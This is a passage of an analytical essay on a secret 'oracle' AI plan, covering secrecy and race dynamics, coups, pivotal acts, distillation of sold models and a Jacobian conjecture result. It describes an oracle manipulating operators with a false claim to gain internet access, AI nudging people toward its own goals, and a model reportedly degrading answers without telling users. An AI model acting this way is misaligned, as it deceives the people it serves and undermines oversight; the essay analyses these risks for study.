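All the arguments for secrecy work best if nobody suspects anything, because suspicion alone can start a race. By 1942, papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals because physicists had stopped publishing them to hide how a bomb might work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that year, concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. Soviet spies had already reported on the Western work, so the letter was at most one cause of the Soviet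 programme.

AI developers could draw the same conclusion if a leading laboratory suddenly stopped publishing or its best researchers disappeared from public view. Bostrom noted that trying to keep something secret sometimes only draws attention to it. Armstrong and colleagues also qualified their own case for keeping private knowledge secret, since secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Trust matters a great deal in their model because lower enmity always lowers the risk.

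The July paper by Fudenberg and Koh shows how distrust can lead to disaster. In one version of its model, each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when both are reasonable and would have preferred to stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

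More transparency can make matters worse in this model. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow, but a project also loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops first. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in transparency can therefore lead projects to wait when both would otherwise have stopped at once, and only a larger improvement reverses this.

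In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark wrote that any slowdown will require companies to share information about their AI development, as well as tools to check that the information is true. He compared this to nuclear arms control. Such checks threaten the secret oracle plan, because an inspector who can confirm that a company has slowed down may also find its hidden oracle.

A defender of the plan could answer that a project won't provoke rivals who don't suspect it, which may be why the 2012 paper specified an oracle that is "entirely secret". But a project can't easily tell whether its oracle is still secret, because a rival may hide its suspicions. If the rival learns only that the project is hiding something, it may fear more than the truth would justify. The project could reassure the rival by showing what it has, but that would give up the secret. A project that is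 suspected of having an oracle but has none is in a worse position, because it has nothing to show.

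## The risks of leaving the questions to a small secret team

A project that hides its oracle also hides its questions from anyone who might object to them. The outcome then depends on a few operators wanting something good for the world, judging correctly which questions will bring it about, and resisting any persuasion in the answers. If they fail at any of this, nobody outside the project knows enough to correct them.

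### What the plan asks of its operators

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in their 2012 paper that an oracle could more easily manipulate operators who are in a hurry or hungry for power. Suppose an oracle adds to its chip design that a rival is three weeks from finishing, and that the oracle could help much more with an internet connection. Operators with plenty of time could check the claim about the rival, but those who already fear losing the race have a reason to believe it, and checking it would use up some of the three weeks.

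Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something that isn't in the child's interest. They think such persuasion matters most where few people hold power. For example, an AI pursuing its own goals might offer a dictator technology or political advantages in return for help. It might also, much less visibly, nudge a person choosing between two actions towards the one that suits the AI. They add that autocratic regimes are more likely to take unwarranted risks because they lack checks and balances. A secret team also lacks these checks and balances, even in a democracy.

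An oracle can tempt its owners even if it never manipulates anyone. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls this moral hazard. People face this temptation mainly while building a sovereign AI, but the users of a task-directed AI face it for as long as they give it tasks. An oracle's operators would face it with every new question.

In a 2017 memo, Yudkowsky responded to such dangers by calling for trustworthy command, meaning that the people in control of a project can be trusted with its power, and for a commitment to the common good. MIRI's strategy summary from the same year includes both conditions. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a project's operators meet them. A project chooses its leaders before it has anything powerful, and people who behave well then may behave differently once they can get an answer to almost any question.

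### Taking power with an oracle's advice

Bill Hibbard thought the main danger of advanced AI was that it could help a small group gain power over everyone else. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) wrote that this was more likely than the conflict between AI and humanity shown in films.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI systems that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, some of them begin to use it to pursue personal aims and gather power. A coup that relies on highly advanced AI might need very few conspirators, whereas a traditional coup needs many, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot.

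*AI-enabled coups*, an analysis by Forethought, treats exclusive access to AI that exceeds human ability in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development as one of the main risk factors. An oracle could advise its owners on all three, but they would still need people to seize buildings and give orders. A coup would therefore be harder for them than for the owners of robot soldiers, though it may still not be very hard. According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026), past coups have succeeded with few troops and excellent timing, as long as the plotters kept other forces from blocking them. Such plotters would most want advice on when to move and whom to win over.

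The same post discusses Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The post calls the decision sensible, but objects that a single private company was deciding by its own criteria who could use the model and who could prepare against it. It also predicts that plotters would try to pressure or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the best AI. Mythos isn't an oracle, because it can carry out attacks itself, but someone has to decide who may question an oracle too. If the oracle is secret, outsiders can't challenge that decision because they don't know about it.

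A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human seizure of power would make it much easier for an AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to help control it. The 2012 paper raises a similar worry about power-hungry operators. Excluding more people also leaves fewer who might notice that the oracle's advice serves its own interests.

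### Putting the questions to a vote

The 2012 paper also suggested a public alternative. Before building the oracle, the project would publish the questions it intended to ask, and each would need the approval of a large majority, such as nine-tenths. Since the oracle wouldn't exist yet, it couldn't influence the vote, and voters wouldn't have seen any answers that might tempt them to ask for more.

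To see how much the size of the majority matters, suppose a committee has ten members who each decide independently whether to approve a question.

| Chance that each member approves | Chance that at least six approve | Chance that at least nine approve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 1% |
| 80% | 97% | 38% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 91% |

If each of the committee's ten members is equally likely to vote yes or no, a question would pass more than a third of the time by simple majority, but almost never by nine-tenths. The nine-tenths rule might also block a good question. If each member has a 20% chance of misunderstanding it and voting no, it fails more than 60% of the time. The protection also depends on members judging the question independently, so the extra votes add little if the project's leader picks ten loyal friends.

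The project needn't lose any of its lead if it holds the vote before it builds the oracle, but operators often can't know what to ask next until they see an answer. In the earlier chip design example, a project with a two-year lead and a fast answer channel had 4.8 months to spare. If every new question required a two-week vote, ten questions would use up almost all of that. A project with a lead of only a few months would have no time to spare even without the votes.

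During a race, publishing the list would cause a bigger problem by revealing to rivals what the project expects to be able to do. In the racing model from the previous section, bitter rivals take more risks when they know their positions in the race. The project might reassure its rivals by letting them vote, but if they held more than a tenth of the votes, they could reject any question about how to stop them. A pivotal act against them would then need the consent of at least some of them, which would make it more like a treaty. The vote therefore works best for questions that threaten nobody in particular, such as how to cure a disease, but the secret oracle plan doesn't need an oracle for those.

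A government could instead keep the questions secret and have a board check the project from inside. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such a board for a scenario in which the United States brings all AGI development into one project. Congress would give the board its powers, and most of its members would be civilians with technical expertise. Developers would have to show the board that a model was safe before training it, using it internally, or giving it access to more systems or data. At each step, work could continue only if a supermajority agreed.

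The board's decisions would be binding, unlike the advice that scientists gave during the Manhattan Project. In 1945, a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and the committee didn't have to follow their recommendations. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's consensus on using the bomb against Japan, but they could object only through reports and petitions.

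Some of the other safeguards would also protect an oracle's operators. Junior staff could halt a training run immediately, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously. The person who carries out a halt would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't talk them out of it. An oracle project could adopt that rule quite easily by keeping whoever holds the off switch away from the oracle's answers.

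Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses will probably be necessary, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can prove those models are safe. In that case, oversight could take much longer than a series of two-week votes, and nobody could say in advance how much longer.

Her board would also leave the hardest decision about an oracle, how the government should use it strategically, to others. The board would judge only whether a model is technically safe, so it could approve an oracle for internal use but have no say in whether officials ask it how to defeat a rival. She admits that technical safety and strategic use can't always be separated, and her proposals don't cover the danger of concentrated power. She does want leaders to plan how they would use a decisive advantage. The plan should be non-violent, leave adversaries their sovereignty and not provoke retaliation,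 though she thinks this may turn out to be impossible.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The safeguards so far concern what operators do once they have a powerful machine. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) thinks much of the harm would come earlier, from the intention to use the machine against other projects. Critch considers a team that plans to use AGI to shut down all its competitors. The team might hack into their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with propaganda against them, or threaten them until they give up. An oracle couldn't do these things itself, but it could write the hacking programs and the propaganda for people to use.

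He expected such a plan to damage the team long before it had a working AGI. The team would have to hire people who accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and it would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and begin to suspect that some might abandon the plan. If they did obtain a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it quickly before anyone could stop them, which would create the danger of rushed operators described in the 2012 paper.

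Competitors would probably find out too, since employees change jobs. Those competitors might then fear for their property and even their lives, and become more desperate to finish first. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that the plan should worry the team's own managers, because a developer willing to break into another company for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

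Critch set out the usual argument for pivotal acts as follows.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepted the first two steps, except that he would say "the world allows" in the second. He denied that the third follows, because the group could show its surprising new capabilities to influential people who had not believed in them, and those people could help to regulate AI. He agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous computers in an emergency, but thought AI developers should not be the ones planning it.

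An oracle would suit this approach fairly well. Its owners could publish a few answers that outsiders could check, without giving anyone else access to the machine. But they would have to reveal that it exists, and they would need time to persuade people before a less careful rival caught up.

Critch proposed replacing the single pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example was a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. One company might design the devices and several governments might install them. He thought this would be safer than having one laboratory do everything, because the world would change gradually. He also thought it would be easier, because nobody would be frightened by a group planning to change the whole world alone. He did not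 predict that humanity would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another reader asked whether the devices would amount to missiles, and what would happen if the suspected AI were in China or Russia. These objections show that an act can still be violent when many institutions share in it, although sharing it gives more people a chance to refuse.

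Critch and his opponents disagreed mainly about whether outsiders would listen. A commenter on Critch's first post thought that supporters of pivotal acts generally agree about the dangers, but see no way to make an institution such as the United Nations care. Those supporters could point out that by 2022 the world had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations. If they are right, a public process may never start. Another commenter described a trade-off in which a project with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. The secret oracle plan relies almost entirely on technical ability, while Critch's process needs a great deal of political ability.

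### Whether MIRI's own plan was a mistake

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) rejects the defence that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be when MIRI made its earlier plans. He had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2004, and thought that its plan of around 2013, to build an AI that would transform the world for the better, was bad even on the evidence of the time. He gave five reasons, which the second column below applies to a secret oracle.

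| Wei Dai's objection | How it bears on a secret oracle |
|---|---|
| The AI would depend on MIRI's own controversial theories about the nature of morality. | It matters less, since people decide what to do with the answers. |
| A small team would probably miss some hidden safety problems. | It applies fully, and secrecy excludes outsiders who might find them. |
| A few people would gain the power to change or destroy the world. | It applies if the answers are as powerful as the plan requires. |
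| Most people would not have agreed to this if they had known. | It applies fully, because the plan depends on their not knowing. |
| The plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. | It applies only if others find out or suspect. |

The second objection is that even if alignment is easy, a small team could never be sure enough of this to justify switching on its machine. A cautious team would therefore never switch it on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that went ahead anyway would be reckless.

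One commenter replied that he would still want a team to act if it had a real solution, had checked it many times and had found a moral way to govern its use. Wei Dai doubted that a team in a secret race could do this. He compared the problem to cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system is secure and found years later that an assumption was wrong. Cryptography is simpler and much better understood, and anyone can look for the mistakes. The commenter answered that experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't prove that nobody can know.

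Byrnes, who offered to argue the other side, accepted that most of these faults were real but thought they were unavoidable. He expected that someone would eventually build superintelligence whatever MIRI did. Even a large international project would probably rely on doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden problems, put some of its staff in a position to seize power, and endanger people who had not consented. If it waited for the world's agreement, someone else would finish first. In his view, MIRI had always argued that its plan was very bad but better than any other, so listing the plan's faults couldn't refute that argument.

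Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and first produce many more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection. Byrnes thought this would speed up all research, including dangerous AI research, because most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety. Byrnes's own argument depends on a belief that superintelligence needs good ideas more than enormous computers. If it needs enormous computers, governments could find and restrict them much more easily, and waiting for wider agreement would be less hopeless than he thought.

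Byrnes rejected Wei Dai's fifth objection more firmly. Wei Dai's evidence included that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had first heard about AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. But Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without planning to build anything, and MIRI could have worked quietly. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail and weren't trying to beat it. A secret oracle project that stayed silent would avoid much of the encouragement Wei Dai complained about.

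Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that MIRI had planned to build such a machine and take over the world. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years. As he understood it, they were trying to solve the technical problem, create a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it for a limited act. After this exchange, Wei Dai removed the words about taking over the world from his post.

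Wei Dai and Habryka were partly talking about different periods. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a friendly AI and that his organisation would be the one to do it. MIRI seems to have turned to task-directed AI between about 2014 and 2016. In a 2017 summary, it described its role as research and said it hoped to share new insights with leading developers. This fits Habryka's account of the later years better than it fits a plan for MIRI to build the AI itself. But Wei Dai believed that Yudkowsky still wanted to be personally involved, and Habryka admitted that he understood much less about the years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential.

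Wei Dai said his objection to the later plan would rest less on moral philosophy and more on the lack of a good task for the AI. If it burned all the GPUs, for example, everyone would start building new ones the next day. Habryka pointed out that MIRI, which had possibly hoped to build a safe AI itself, stopped when it concluded that its approach wouldn't work. MIRI made the cautious choice in Wei Dai's dilemma, though it never faced the temptation of having a working machine.

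## How selling AI answers to the public changes the plan

The secret oracle plan assumes that only a few operators have an oracle. The companies that build the most capable AI now sell much of it to anyone who pays. Customers can use these products as oracles by asking a question and reading the answer, though many aren't strictly oracles because they can also run programs and use other software.

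### What others gain from a release

Competitors learn from a public release that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner ran within weeks of the first. Developers who know that a breakthrough is real can put all their effort into repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less computing power.

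A competitor can also buy the answers without building anything:

time until a rival has similar answers = the shorter of (time to build a similar model) and (time until it can buy one)

Suppose a rival would need eight months to match a company's new model. If the company starts selling the model's answers after two months, the rival can get similar answers then. In the earlier chip example, the project needed 1.2 months to get and check a design and six more to use it, so its rival could order a similar design long before the first chips were ready. The company's only remaining exclusive advantage is whatever its private models can do that its public ones can't.

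Customers may still get worse answers than the company's own staff. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation revealed that the model would weaken its responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Answers about AI research extend a lead fastest, so restricting even very few requests can protect much of the seller's advantage.

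Customers can also lose access suddenly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release. The order barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers regained access on 1 July, so a rival that depended on bought answers would have gone without them for nearly three weeks.

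The episode also shows how much a government can learn about an AI on public sale, and how quickly it can intervene. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, so officials may get a model's answers before customers do. Anthropic also helped defenders by giving selected organisations Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. A project that planned to stop its rivals by hacking would then face opponents who had already used a similar AI to look for the same weaknesses.

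Some buyers are people the seller would rather not help. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems.

### Training a competitor on bought answers

That technique is called distillation. Developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep its best responses and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026),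 a former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

Much of the value lies in the teacher model's reasoning. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model learned to solve mathematics problems from different kinds of training material. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

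| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No additional material | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Reasoning helped enormously on the easier problems and only a little on the harder ones. An oracle that gave bare answers would therefore be a poor teacher in some subjects, and one that could say only yes or no would be worse still. The confinement that makes an oracle less useful also makes it harder to copy. Commercial developers can go only part of the way, because customers want explanations. Google did begin to hide its Gemini models' reasoning, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, attributed to fear of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

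Distillers try to recover what the seller hides. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, DeepSeek, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. It also used Claude to grade answers, which gave it a way to train its own model by trial and error. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

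MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. It would still have needed time to train on the data. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a training run, and the leader keeps advancing during that time.

Selling access also gave Anthropic a view of its rivals' work that the owners of a secret oracle would not get. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

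Sellers could block more distillation if they accepted fewer customers or gave less informative answers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products, though she was speaking of misuse in general (Toner 2026). Buyers may be better off if sellers fail to block distillation. In the economic model in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a small firm saves on data by distilling a larger firm's model and can then charge less. Distillation can also raise the quality of the models on the market, which helps users but hurts anyone who wants to be the only owner of a capable machine.

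### The American accusation and China's defence

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations.

| Company | What the agencies accused it of |
|---|---|
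| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025 for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool with hidden instructions |
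| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also disputed DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which they said left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken. They said only that the Chinese state was likely aware of the campaigns. They recommended, among other things, that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

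American officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitment. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

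In a blunter public defence dated 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That is a reasonable argument against a Chinese model having copied an American one released a few weeks earlier, because there would hardly have been time to train it, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older models. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China hit back the day after the September accusation.

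### How much of the gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argued that the effect of distillation has been oversold. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. He thought the largest gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are mainly useful for getting it started. They aren't essential even for that, since DeepSeek had trained one reasoning model without them, though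 less efficiently.

Copied answers may also fail to teach a student how to recover from mistakes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives this as one reason imitation works badly on long tasks. Suppose a teacher and its student each make a mistake in 1% of steps, but the teacher repairs nine out of ten mistakes and the student repairs none. On a task of 100 steps, the teacher finishes without a lasting mistake about 90% of the time and the student only 37%, even though they look almost equally good on any single step.

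Lambert took a middle position. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were far too few to matter much, but he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully if used well. Improvement isn't guaranteed, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker one worse. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of using three other companies' models too.

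Epoch AI estimated that the leading companies have about ten times as much computing power as the poorer ones, and guessed that distillation narrows this gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut the computing power a student model needed to a third, for example, the gap would fall to just over threefold. Much of the evidence comes from small models, which perform worse the smaller they are. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

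In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became a test case for whether distillation explains Chinese progress. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain the model's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that it challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Ball's judgement is somewhat more credible because his employer has an interest in the opposite conclusion. However, Moonshot was among the companies Anthropic had accused of distillation, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Chinese developers had also obtained smuggled chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* argues that Chinese researchers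 deliberately sought to distil step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build.

The evidence suggests that buying an AI's answers gives rivals a useful shortcut but probably doesn't fully explain their progress. Even a shortcut could cause an oracle project to fail. The project in the earlier timing example had a two-year lead and 4.8 months to spare, so it would fail if it sold answers that saved its rival five months.

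### Why developers sell anyway

Developing frontier AI now takes far more money than the small group with a final insight that Bostrom described would usually have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI expected leading laboratories to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of GPUs. These laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, many of which never lead to a product.

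Customers help pay for AI development and give investors a reason to pay for the rest. By late 2025, public estimates had a company like OpenAI spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. A company would need about 2.3 million customers paying $200 a month to raise $5.5 billion a year, before the cost of the computers that answer their questions. A secret project would have to find that money without showing anyone what it had bought. A wealthy government might manage this, but a startup would struggle. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing about a week before it released Fable 5, and listed companies have to disclose much more about their business than private ones.

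Sales also use computing power that researchers want. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of capacity. Competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the removal untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to serve subscribers.

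### Safe Superintelligence and the case for gradual release

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, set out to avoid this. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that the company's purpose was to build safe superintelligence. It planned a "straight shot", meaning it would not sell weaker products along the way.

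In November 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how a company without products could compete. SSI had raised $3 billion, enough for only six or seven months of experiments at OpenAI's estimated rate of spending. Sutskever answered that his competitors spend much of their money on answering customers' questions and on engineers and salespeople, so the difference in what remains for research is a lot smaller. He also thought important ideas could be tested with little compute. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom, needed two GPUs, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed between eight and 64.

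These examples partly support the early picture of a small team with a decisive insight. But Sutskever agreed that a company trying to build the best system benefits from much more computing power, especially if everyone uses the same approach. Google invented the transformer and published it, and other companies then used it to build products that compete with Google's. A small secret team might still find the next such idea, but to turn it into a lead, the team would need either to keep it secret for a long time or to have a great deal of hardware.

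When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe." He liked being free of daily competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take longer than expected, and because over the previous year he had come to see more value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it. He expected visibly powerful AI to make governments, the public and AI companies take safety more seriously.

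This is close to the case that OpenAI and other developers make for gradual release. As Patel summarised it, the public gets used to a series of AIs and can prepare for what comes next. He also argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. As a small example, Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which no outsider could have done if the model had been kept inside a secret project.

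The usual objection is that each release also speeds up the race. It shows rivals what to aim for, gives them answers to learn from and forces them to respond with products of their own. Companies can't show AI to the public without showing it to competitors, and much depends on which of the two reacts faster. The US government restricted Fable 5 within three days, whereas a competitor would have needed months to train a copy. But the government lifted its restrictions 18 days later, and an approach that relies on society's preparations needs them to last longer than that.

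Sutskever said that even with a straight shot, SSI would release its AI gradually, and the only question was what to release first. He imagined something like a very able student that would learn different jobs after its release, quite unlike an oracle in a box. He also hoped that companies would work together on safety and that someone would find a way to cap the power of the strongest AIs. SSI resembles the secret oracle plan in that it has no customers and keeps its ideas to itself (he declined to discuss one during the interview). But it has never hidden its existence, and he described no intention of stopping anyone else.

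### The Jacobian conjecture and paying users

A mathematical result from July 2026 gives some idea of what can happen when a publicly sold model produces an oracle-level answer. Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of coordinates into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. In its modern form, from 1939, the conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can always undo the first.

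The counterexample sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using a proof-checking program dated the day after the match.

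This was almost an ideal answer for a boxed oracle. People had failed to find it for decades but could check it in minutes. It is about 94 characters long, so even a channel of one bit a minute could deliver it in half a day. Like an answer about the Riemann hypothesis, it would not have stopped a rival. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg compares it to a stone tablet that says only that cancer can be cured. People want to learn something from an answer, and this one came with little explanation.

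Alpöge had advantages over an ordinary customer. He worked for Anthropic, and according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, he had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the question. Alpöge may also have had more computing time or fewer restrictions than paying customers. But Anthropic had been selling the model he used, Fable 5, again since 1 July, and paying customers could use it on the day of the match, if necessary by buying credits on top of their subscriptions.

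So a competitor with the right mathematician might have found the same answer, but none is known to have found it first. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that AI was abysmal at thinking of good questions, which he considered a large part of a mathematician's skill. If that holds in other fields, customers will get very different value from the same oracle, and a company whose staff know best what to ask will keep an advantage after it starts selling answers.

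Once someone publishes an answer, others catch up quickly. SonOfLilit's *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes how a user who isn't a mathematician showed the counterexample to one copy of Fable and asked it to write hints that wouldn't give the solution away. A second copy then tried to find the counterexample from the hints, and the user adjusted them until it succeeded. This suggests how a rival that had seen one of an oracle's answers could work backwards to the method, although the second copy's discovery wasn't independent, because the hints came from the solution.

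Alpöge posted his result immediately, but a customer who got a valuable chip design might keep it quiet. Selling answers to the public therefore lets many more people try a small version of the secret oracle plan. None of them would have much of a lead, since other customers could ask the same thing. The seller could also refuse the most dangerous requests or notice a suspicious pattern of requests.

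### Which secrets survive public sale

Selling an oracle affects each of its owners' four possible secrets differently.

| Secret | What happens when the oracle goes on sale |
|---|---|
| That it exists | Everyone learns of it, including rivals and governments. |
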